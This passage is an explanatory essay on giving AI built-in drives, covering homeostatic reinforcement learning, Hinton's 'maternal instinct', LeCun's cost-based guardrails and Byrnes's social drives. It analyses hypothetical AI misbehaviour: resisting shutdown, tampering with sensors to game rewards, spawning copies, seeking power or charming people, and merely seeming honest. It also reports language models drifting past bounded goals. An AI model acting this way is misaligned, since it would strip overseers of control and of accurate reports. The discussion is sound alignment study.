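Over 20 runs of each version, the trained agents helped only in the two versions with the added drive. Of these, agents that could not see their partner passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could see their partner passed it more selectively. The result was the same when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five cells, and in an open field where either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it.

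Yoshida and Man then removed the direct view of the partner's energy. Each agent now displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy by a fixed rule. The rule was the same for both agents, so the possessor could learn to infer its own energy from its own expression and then apply what it had learned to its partner's. In the row of cells, the pair survived for the following number of steps on average:

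| Version | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Reads the partner, own drive only | 342–356 |
| Added drive only | 2,147 |
| Reads the partner and has the added drive | 2,625–2,812 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the possessors in the first row hardly fed their partners.

Yoshida and Man describe the helping as "emergence", which is generous, since they had put the partner's need into the possessor's reward. The more informative finding is that knowing about another's need was not enough to make the possessor help. However, the experiment was not a fair test of whether self-interest can lead to helping. The run ended for both agents if the partner starved, which might seem to give even a selfish possessor a reason to help, but the reward formula contains no penalty for the end of a run.

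Inferring energy from expressions also worked only because both agents expressed their energy in the same way. A robot could not learn to recognise hunger in a person from its own battery level, because people express hunger differently.

### From vulnerability to care

Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had argued for such machines in 2019, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They proposed building robots from soft materials with many sensors. These robots could be damaged and would have to keep themselves in working order, so events would matter to them by affecting their survival. If a robot's feelings were also tied to those of others, Man and Damasio expected it to treat others well.

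Yoshida and Man define such a machine as vulnerable when a worse internal state makes that state harder to correct. For example, a robot that moves more slowly as its battery runs down takes longer to reach the charger, and so loses more charge on the way.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues, 2025) argues that care can grow out of vulnerability without a designer adding it. On this account, a machine that can be damaged and can die has to maintain itself, and the best way to do so over a long period is to keep many options open. The paper calls this empowerment, meaning the machine's influence over what happens next. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so a far-sighted machine learns to understand them and keep the helpful ones in good condition. It also controls its own body imperfectly, so it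 has no sharp line between itself and the world, and it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

They also expect a mortal machine to avoid drastic gambles, including those that would endanger people, once it has learned that some damage is permanent.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the experiments it cites give mixed support. Christov-Moore and colleagues call Yoshida and Man's study the most relevant, but in that study vulnerable agents did not help until the designers added the partner's drive. In another simulation they cite, an agent that sought the greatest variety of future actions and states gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. But this happened when the agent's representation included the pet's states, so the pet's freedom probably counted towards the agent's own goal,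 much as the partner's drive did in Yoshida and Man's study.

The argument also applies only to partners the machine needs. A farmer who depends on horses keeps them healthy, but may stop keeping them after buying a tractor. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that cooperation is beneficial when agents are sufficiently interdependent, but a machine that becomes more capable than people may depend on them less and less.

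### Several bounded goals in place of one unbounded goal

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, draws a different lesson from homeostasis. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), a forum post written with a co-author who uses the name Three Laws, he argues that AI systems should have many goals, each with a level that is enough. The post develops ideas he first published in 2017 and 2018. His proposal does not require the machine to be vulnerable, and the goals can be tasks as well as bodily needs.

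Pihlakas is responding to a standard worry in AI safety, a machine that turns everything into paperclips because more paperclips always score higher. He suggests a score of the form

$$-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the present level of goal *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>*\* its target and *w<sub>i</sub>* its importance. Suppose an agent should have 100 units each of food and water. If the score simply added the amounts, 200 units of food and no water would be as good as the right mixture. With squared errors and equal weights of 1, the unbalanced result scores −20,000 and the right mixture scores 0. An agent with such goals would make its hundred paperclips and then rest or turn to something else.

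Pihlakas lists several remaining problems. An agent that always attends to its largest deficit may dither, as Tyrrell's first animals did. If one target is impossible to reach, the agent may spend all its effort on it forever, so it needs some way to give up.

A commenter on the post raised a harder problem. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips and dislikes effort could rent a server and run a copy of itself that does not dislike effort. The copy could then work tirelessly to make the count ever more certain, for example by building a fortress around the paperclips. Pihlakas replied that bounded goals are necessary but not sufficient, that a properly built agent would have other goals that the fortress would harm, and that it would be held responsible for what its copy did. The first point is reasonable, but the rest of the reply assumes that the agent's other goals cover everything a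 fortress might damage and that it cares about being held responsible. Another commenter liked the design for AI of roughly human ability but did not expect it to make a much more powerful system safe.

### Machines that could not stop at enough

Pihlakas (2024) also tested whether learning programs can handle such goals. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, he placed agents in a small grid world where they lost points for having too little or too much food. He trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, in several configurations, for about a million steps each. He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, though only once per task. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between runs.

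| Task | Random moves | Best trained algorithm | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Share one source of food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The learning agents mastered the task when they could eat without limit, but when they had to stop at the right amount, they did no better than an agent moving at random. An agent following simple hand-written rules succeeded, so the task was possible. The scoring may have contributed to the failure, because it rewarded eating as well as penalizing excess. Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition, eating beyond the set point earns nothing, and Yoshida and Man's agents learned successfully with that kind of reward.

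In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku an even simpler task. At each of 100 steps, the model read its internal level and chose how much to consume, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one variable to hold near its target. With two independent variables, they often did well at first and then let one rise far past its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. Near the end, it consumed 310, 315, 320 and then 325 units in successive steps.

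One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the experiment is poor evidence about current systems. It does show that a model can handle a bounded goal correctly at first and later behave as if the goal had no limit. The models received the goal in their instructions, not through training, so the experiment does not test Pihlakas's recommendation that developers build bounded goals into training.

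### Resisting shutdown

An agent motivated to survive might resist shutdown or correction, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable machines may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. Comparing the two dangers reduces neither, and they do not test their hope that vulnerable machines would accept correction more readily.

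Their own definitions make the problem worse than this short reply suggests. They define death as a state in which the agent can no longer influence anything, which includes permanent shutdown, and they expect a far-sighted agent to avoid any path that leads to it. They don't count a state as death if an outside reset can bring the agent back, so a machine that trusted its operators to restart it might tolerate a pause.

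Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, whether a robot has a reason to resist being switched off depends on its energy level and on how the designer scores the off state. Suppose the robot's energy is at its set point of 100. Its drive is zero and cannot fall further, so its total future reward can never be more than zero. If shutdown only ends the rewards, the robot loses nothing by it. At an energy level of 60, however, it could still gain up to 1,600 by recharging, so it has a reason to delay shutdown until it has done so. If the designer instead treats being off as an energy level of 0, shutdown gives a fully charged robot a reward of −10,000, and it has a strong reason to resist.

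This gives some support to Pihlakas, who argues that an agent whose goals are satisfied has no strong reason to stop people from changing them. He also proposes that the agent should expect its targets to change and have the goal of being agreeable to its operators. But a working machine seldom has all its goals satisfied, because batteries run down and new tasks arrive. An agent may also see new targets as a mistake if it judges them by its present ones. Pihlakas concedes that the details still need work and testing, and he is still planning tests of whether agents let others change their goals.

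### Tampering with the sensor

A homeostatic agent has to estimate from what it senses how much an outcome will reduce its drive, and the estimate can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals work for saccharine, which has no calories, because its sweet taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. Similarly, thirsty animals will work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if the animal's estimates are right on average. Otherwise, they warn, "pathological conditions could emerge".

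An AI that could alter its own sensors could give itself the equivalent of saccharine. If it fixed its energy reading at 100, its measured drive would stay at zero even if it never found a charger. A bounded goal does not prevent this and may make it easier, because the agent has to fake only one fixed value.

Pihlakas expects the scoring in his grid worlds to prevent agents from gaming it, because doing well on one goal cannot make up for neglecting another. That stops an agent from eating instead of drinking, but an agent that could set every reading to its target would still get a perfect score. None of his agents could change its readings directly, so the experiments do not test for this kind of gaming.

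Making the robot vulnerable is a better defence, because a robot that fakes its battery reading still runs out of power. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a machine exposed to damage has to keep track of whether its sensors are working. A far-sighted robot would therefore have good reason not to deceive itself about its needs.

A robot does not have the same reason to be accurate about a person's hunger as about its own, because it comes to no harm when the person goes without food. If its drive includes half of the person's hunger, it can reduce that drive by setting its estimate of the hunger to zero. Yoshida and Man's possessor could not do this, because they trained the part that read expressions only for accuracy, using the possessor's own states. The possessor also could not make its partner look well fed without feeding it. A robot living with people might find a way to do so,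 for example by persuading them to say that they are fine.

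## Hinton's maternal instincts and LeCun's built-in guardrails

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that AI companies give their systems "maternal instincts". He wanted machines far more intelligent than people to care about people. Yoshida and Man had made a simulated agent feed its partner by adding the partner's hunger to its own drive, and Hinton wanted care that was just as reliable. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that he had been proposing something similar for years, and he had published a design.

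### A mother instead of an assistant

Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any task (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doubts that people could control such a system. A superintelligence, in his comparison, could manage people as easily as an adult manages a three-year-old by offering sweets (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

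Hinton then looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only one, a baby and its mother. A baby cannot force its mother to do anything, but she responds to its crying because she cares. Hinton said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to build such an instinct but thought that researchers had to work on it. He argued that the instinct might last because most caring AI mothers would not want people to die, and so would not want to remove it. A mother offered a pill that would end her concern for her baby would refuse it for the same reason. This is a good argument about a machine that already cares in the right way, but a machine with a distorted form of care would have the same reason to keep it. Hinton also said only "most", and one powerful exception could cause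 a disaster.

Hinton has since become more specific about what the instinct must do and less sure that it would last. In November 2025 he said that AI must care about people more than about itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) turns this into a rule for neural networks. The network learns to care early, and later rewards cannot change this. However valuable its own goals become, violating the limits set by that care must never be worthwhile.

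At the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, Hinton again argued that AI should be like a mother rather than an obedient assistant, as Magdaleno (2026) reports in *KI als Mutter* (AI as Mother). But he questioned whether a protective drive could survive in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). As well as a maternal instinct, he called that autumn for independent evaluators to test AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

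### LeCun's design

LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he replied that an AI system should be able to act only towards the goals that people give it, within strict guardrails. These include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared these built-in objectives to the instincts and drives of animals.

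The technical design comes from a position paper by LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central part is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen if the machine takes certain actions. This would supply the foresight that Grand thought norns lacked. To choose an action, the machine goes through these steps:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
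2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has a good plan.
6. The machine performs the first action, or the first few, and then starts again.

The cost of a state *s* is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

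The *IC* terms make up the intrinsic cost, which measures the machine's immediate "discomfort". The designer fixes these terms, and the machine cannot change them by learning. LeCun's examples of sources of discomfort include low energy reserves, excessive force on the body, handling dangerous tools and the pain of nearby people. Some of these terms are drives in the older sense, such as the one for low energy, which does the same job as AIBO's hunger.

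The *TC* terms form the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. It retrieves past states from memory, along with the intrinsic costs that came later, and adjusts itself to predict those costs from the states. For example, a knife lying at the edge of a counter hurts nobody, so its intrinsic cost may be zero, but if knives have fallen from there before, the critic can give that state a high cost.

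The weights *u* and *v* determine how much each term counts. Another module, the configurator, sets them to suit the task.

### A knife and a bystander

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink while a person is standing in the way. Suppose also that each step adds 1 point to the robot's penalty, and that the guardrail scores the predicted danger to the person from 0 to 1 and adds 50 times that score.

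| Plan | Steps | Predicted danger | Cost without guardrail | Cost with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm straight across | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 42 |
| Carry the knife round behind the person | 6 | 0.02 | 6 | 7 |
| Wait for the person to move | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The guardrail makes the robot go round instead of swinging the knife straight across. The robot plans again after one step. If the person has stepped back and the danger on the remaining route has risen to 0.5, the cost of going on would be 5 + 25 = 30, so the robot waits.

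The main attraction of the design is that nobody had to write a rule for a person who steps back. LeCun argues that an objective is easier to engineer than a complete behaviour and works better in unexpected conditions. But the guardrail depends on the robot's predictions. If the cameras miss the person, the predicted danger is zero for every plan, and the guardrail does not stop the robot from swinging the knife.

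The robot's choice also depends on the weight. At a weight of 5 instead of 50, swinging has a cost of 6 and going round has a cost of 6.1, so the robot swings. In the 2022 formula, a guardrail only adds to a plan's cost, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The terms are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights and leave a term with little influence. A firm limit would be safer. For instance, the robot could reject every plan with a predicted danger above 0.1 and stop if no plan passed.

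Another gap comes from the way the machine acquires skills. Planning is slow, so LeCun wants the machine to train a fast policy that imitates its best plans. When this policy is in control, the machine acts without using the world model or evaluating the cost. A robot that learned to handle knives by careful planning could later handle them by habit, without checking whether that is safe around children.

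LeCun has since worked mainly on the world model. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to pick up and place objects in laboratories new to the model. The arms planned much as the 2022 paper describes, but their cost function measured only how far the predicted scene was from a picture of the goal. Because the function had no term for people, the experiment supports the planning method but did not test the guardrails. LeCun later left Meta and founded a company to develop world models.

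Other researchers have tested predictive guardrails on AI agents built from language models, which differ considerably from LeCun's design. *SafePred* (2026) used a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions on a computer. On one benchmark, compliance with safety policies was 54.8% without a guardrail and 97.6% with it, though the best competing method, which did not predict consequences this way, reached 92.9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrails sometimes kept agents from completing their tasks.

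### Care or submission

Hinton and LeCun both want to build something like a drive into AI, but they disagree about who should be in charge. Hinton thinks that keeping a superintelligence subservient won't work, while LeCun makes subservience one of his two main guardrails. Boran quotes Hinton's reason for preferring a mother to an assistant: "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to dismiss the AI protects people from someone who would switch off a caring one for bad reasons, but it also leaves them unable to dismiss one that cares badly.

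If a man told his household AI to stop reminding him to take his heart medicine, a submissive system would stop, while a maternal one might keep reminding him or hide the tablets in his food. LeCun's system has objectives for both submission and empathy, so its response would depend on how they are weighted, and he has not said how to set the weights.

LeCun also disagrees that a mother and baby are the only model. In posts that Futurism reported before this exchange, he pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. The example shows that intelligence alone doesn't make someone seize control. But a leader's staff have human motives, depend on their salaries and are not vastly more capable than everyone else. LeCun answers that designers would choose an AI assistant's drives, so the disagreement depends on whether they can specify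 the right drives and keep them in place.

### Objections to built-in care

Instincts respond to signals, which others can exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's open beak and calls trigger the warbler's parental behaviour. A person could likewise fake distress to make a caring AI break another rule. LeCun noted that parental instincts lead people to look after helpless animals of other species, which he counted in favour of the idea because humans would be another species to an AI. But the same tendency leads some people to give pets the care they might have given a child. A machine might similarly find something that satisfied its instinct more easily than people do.

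Human parents are harder to divert from their own young than warblers are. Few would exchange their child for a more appealing one. An AI with a similar attachment to particular individuals might resist this kind of exploitation, but nobody yet knows how to build such an attachment.

Parental care also varies. Some mothers neglect or abandon their children, and devoted ones get exhausted. A designer could leave out fatigue and many of the other needs that compete with care, but Hinton expects AI to develop a drive to survive even if nobody builds one in. This is presumably why he wants AI to care about people more than about itself.

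A caring mother may still overrule her child. This is usually right for a toddler near a road, but adults expect to decide for themselves, even if they decide badly. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton has come close to conceding the problem. In remarks that Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

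Boran finds the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. She adds that scholars dispute whether a maternal instinct exists in the form Hinton assumes. The proposal doesn't need the word "maternal", since fathers and adoptive parents also care for children. But if people learn much of their parenting from others, there may be no compact instinct for engineers to copy.

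The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, and the simulation does not guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change. The biological part of this objection is weaker, because Yoshida and Man's agents had no hormones and still fed their partners, which is the kind of behaviour that matters for safety. Hinton would probably not accept that machines can only simulate minds. *Hinton吹哨了* (Hinton Blows the Whistle) (听雨, 2026) reports that he said in a June 2026 interview that he believes AI systems are already conscious. But a conscious machine need not be kind, so his belief doesn't answer Thagard's doubt about changing incentives.

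The most serious difficulty is that neither Hinton nor LeCun has specified how a machine would recognise what is good for a person. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined LeCun's version in a 2023 essay, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on this, such as making the machine feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, so Byrnes had to guess how it might work. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate from 1 to 10 whether anyone nearby was happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network would learn to predict their ratings, and the designers would then freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost.

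Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it endlessly, which would earn it excellent ratings. The AI might also make films with strange textures that the frozen network scored higher than any real happy person. Planning causes both failures, because a search for the lowest cost is also a search for mistakes in how the cost is measured. LeCun made the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that the machine could not drift towards bad behaviour, but this would also preserve the mistakes. The critic adds another source of error because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything it was trained on.

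The other terms could make matters worse. If the AI has a drive to keep its battery charged and thinks people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them into doing so or to arrange a power supply that doesn't need their permission. Byrnes argues that removing the battery term would not be enough, because curiosity and ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar reasons to seek control. Treating the AI well would not be enough either, because it might return the kindness only while that served its other goals.

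Byrnes's examples do not show that every version of LeCun's design would fail, and he accepts that kindness can be built in principle, since most people have it. Today's language models also have a much richer concept of human welfare than a classifier of smiles, and a built-in drive might be tied to that learned concept. But Yoshida and Man's agents could see that a partner was hungry and still not feed it. Hinton also distinguishes understanding what people want from caring about them, using the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. He thinks greater intelligence might make people safer if AI's main concern were their well-being, but that at present its main concern is whatever goal it has been given.

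## Byrnes's proposal to give AI human-like social drives

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun for not specifying how a machine would recognise what is good for people, has spent several years on his own answer. He is trying to work out which innate mechanisms sometimes make people kind, so that programmers could build something similar into AI.

### A learner and its innate rewards

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out almost empty and acquires everything a person knows. It makes up more than 90% of the brain, according to the chapter *Two subsystems*. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is innate. It controls reflexes and supplies the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns, so that pain is bad and eating when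 hungry is good. Byrnes calls the circuits behind these rewards innate drives. In his usage, a drive doesn't have to grow stronger as a need goes unmet.

Norns had a similar arrangement, in which chemical reactions fixed by their genes rewarded a brain that learned. Byrnes goes much further and traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to innate rewards. He defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good. The desire lasts only while the concept keeps predicting reward.

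Byrnes therefore thinks that the reward function, the code that computes reward, will largely determine what a future AI wants. He is writing about "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that works on the brain's principles. It would learn continually, plan with a world model as LeCun's design does, and receive rewards from code its programmers wrote. If that code is wrong, he expects the AI not to care whether people live or die.

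Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from learning to predict reward, since another person's pain resembles one's own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the resemblance is weak and that brains readily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. He argues that if other people's pain brings no punishment of its own, the learner will eventually stop minding it. Yoshida and Man's selfish agents, which ignored a hungry partner, fit his view, though they were far simpler than a brain.

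### How a fixed circuit could reward a friend's happiness

Suppose your friend Zoe gets a job she wanted, and you are pleased for her. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit produced that pleasure, which acts as a reward. But your genes specified the circuit before you had met Zoe or learned what a job is. In the cortex, such concepts are unlabelled patterns, which Byrnes compares to entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Nothing marks one of them as "my friend is happy". This is a version of the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science. Norns avoided it because the game activated the right neuron whenever they looked at food.

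Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Fear of spiders is a simpler case that illustrates its parts. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for things that skitter like spiders. When the detector fires, the body becomes aroused and attention jumps to the spider. Another part of the brain, a "short-term predictor", learns which patterns in the cortex accompany this arousal. Later it can trigger the arousal by itself, so a person gets nervous on hearing that there is a spider behind them. Without the jump in attention, somebody who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift.

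With Zoe, the steps are:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". A predictor extends this signal to people who are not in the room.
2. Another predictor has learned from your own experience which patterns in the cortex go with your own pleasure.
3. When the signal for a person comes on, your brain stops attending to your own body for a fraction of a second. The patterns for feelings then settle into whatever fits the thought of Zoe, and the one for pleasure becomes active.
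4. The predictor for pleasure responds as it would if the pleasure were yours.
5. An innate circuit receives "person" and "pleasure" together, and treats the combination as someone else's pleasure.

The circuit needs no information about Zoe or jobs, because it only has to combine two signals that are the same in everyone.

Whether the result feels good depends on two more quantities. One runs from enemy to friend, and the other, a brief burst of arousal, reflects how much is at stake in dealing with this person. Byrnes gives no equation, but in simplified form his description amounts to

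$$r = f \times a \times p$$

where *r* is the reward, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, *a* is the arousal, and *p* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. With invented numbers:

| Event | *f* | *a* | *p* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour gets good news | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Your boss gets good news | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Your boss is upset | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
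| A rival gets good news | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.36 |
| A rival is upset | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.36 |

The same circuit thus produces both compassion and spite.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. Animal experiments are compatible with his account but also with other explanations. For example, rats will free a trapped companion if they are on friendly terms with it, but Byrnes points out that they may just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

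### Sympathy and approval

*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

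In Byrnes's proposal, the same circuit also produces the desire for approval. Eye contact strongly activates the detectors for people, and somebody who looks you in the eye is usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore often responds to another person's pleasure just when that person is pleased with you, and you learn to seek more of it. A face moving at the right intensity was enough to satisfy Kismet's social drive, whereas this reward depends on what the other person seems to feel.

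Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but it also gives them a reason to look away, since that ends their own discomfort too. They may also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than human or as doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people often pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks they do so partly because they enjoy imagining how compassionate they look.

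Sympathy also motivates people to make others happy against their wishes, for instance by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks that the desire for approval usually outweighs this motive.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces much of helpfulness, credit-seeking, status-seeking and obedience to norms to Approval Reward. People can get this reward from an imagined audience as well as a real one, because the predictors respond to thoughts. He would not be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day. He identifies the feeling this reward produces with pride, and thinks it gradually shapes what people want to be.

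### Building the drives into a machine

Byrnes turned to AI directly in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that a research group has a brain-like AGI that lies and cheats to get its reward. In this scenario, other groups will probably have one within a year or two, attempts to halt development have failed, and the programmers ask him what reward function to write.

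Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two hostile rewards by making the AI regard everyone as a friend. But his circuit detects other people's feelings using the same patterns that represent one's own, so a machine with no capacity for spite might misread spiteful people. He allows that the machine may need a little of that capacity, perhaps only during training.

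The design has three requirements:

- **Concepts of human emotions that programmers can find and label.** Byrnes leans towards looking for them in the machine's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues found such patterns in Claude, which is encouraging, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning and its patterns might shift.
- **A tendency to apply these concepts to people.** Detectors for faces and speech could direct the machine's attention, and it could receive some reward for attending to people.
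- **A link from these thoughts to reward.** Watching online videos could exercise sympathy. Approval requires people who respond to the machine itself, for example by saying "great!" when it solves a problem. The programmers could choose whose approval counts, a power that Byrnes notes parents of teenagers lack.

Sympathy alone would be disastrous in a powerful machine, which might keep everyone on heroin, much as in Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's design. He hopes that approval would add pride in being honest and respect for what people want, so that the machine would refuse some actions however much pleasure they produced. If sympathy is too strong, it will override this pride, and if it is too weak, it will have no effect. He infers that there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without taking over, but he doesn't know where it lies. Even if he is right, a machine in that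 range might balance the two motives badly.

Byrnes discusses how the plan could fail. The machine might sympathise with the wrong things, spending resources on teddy bears or ignoring people. It might also obey society's norms while slowly changing them to suit its own aims, though he thinks a machine with foresight and pride in its conduct could notice this and object.

The remaining worry is that honesty may depend on some chance of exposure, which a superintelligence could eliminate. Byrnes examines his own honesty and finds that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him, even if the person he would lie to would hardly mind. Yet he is untroubled by annoying people with an opinion he believes is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive without any risk of exposure, but only under the right conditions. This evidence is thin because it comes from the introspection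 of one person, who has never had a superintelligence's power.

### A plan he expects to fail

Suppose the machine wants the approval of a programmer called Hugh. Hugh approves only when the machine has made a good impression, but he sometimes approves when it has been dishonest. The machine will probably learn to seem honest, because that is easier than being honest.

Byrnes prefers to start with something the machine enjoys for its own sake. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers, and then take pride in being wine lovers themselves. Similarly, a machine that innately disliked confusion might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes thinks his own honesty developed this way, though he is still unsure how the mechanism works.

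Byrnes's favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives worse. The machine might be wrong, or people might ignore it when it was right. It might escape and act on its own if it cared too much about the future, and it would neglect what mattered if it cared too little.

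He has also found no comfortable answer to whether people should keep training the machine with labels that mark its actions as honest or dishonest. If they continue, new technologies will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant. If they stop, the machine's understanding will go on changing until its earlier lessons lose their meaning. Byrnes mostly favours continuing the training, because human society already works that way.

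Every version of Byrnes's plan would benefit from a complete working model of human emotions, which nobody yet has. He next intends to study how differences in innate drives produce different personalities, since some people grow up to be far more truthful and considerate than others.

### The argument in *Asterisk*

An essay in *Asterisk* magazine makes a broader case for studying the brain's reward systems. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. According to the essay, AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals networks should learn from.

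Some of the evidence is anatomical. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if the innate part holds detailed instructions while the cortex needs only a general method of learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

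Songbirds offer a closer parallel to Byrnes's theory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the memorised song, but the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on what the bird has learned and who is listening. This is good evidence that innate systems can use learned information to compute rewards, but it doesn't test Byrnes's circuit for compassion.

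An essay in *Asterisk* suggests comparing the innate circuits of related species that have different social instincts. It says this could turn Hinton's appeal to maternal instinct into a speculative research programme. The work would take several years and require very large brain-mapping projects, and the essay concedes that even a perfect understanding of the human brain might not show how to steer a superintelligence.

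### Cruelty, status and language models

Human social drives also produce cruelty. Byrnes's remedy is a machine that treats everyone as a friend, and so would take no pleasure in other people's suffering. But much cruelty requires only indifference, and his design keeps sympathy, the source of the motive to look away from suffering. He argues that a machine without spite could still oppose bullies, because it would sympathise with their victims and could plan how to stop them.

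Status-seeking is harder to remove because it comes from Approval Reward, which Byrnes wants as a source of pride and honesty. A superintelligence that craved admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes replies that people also care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom nobody can brainwash. This example shows that a desire for approval need not become a desire to control the audience, but it is less reassuring about a machine that has both desires, as most people do.

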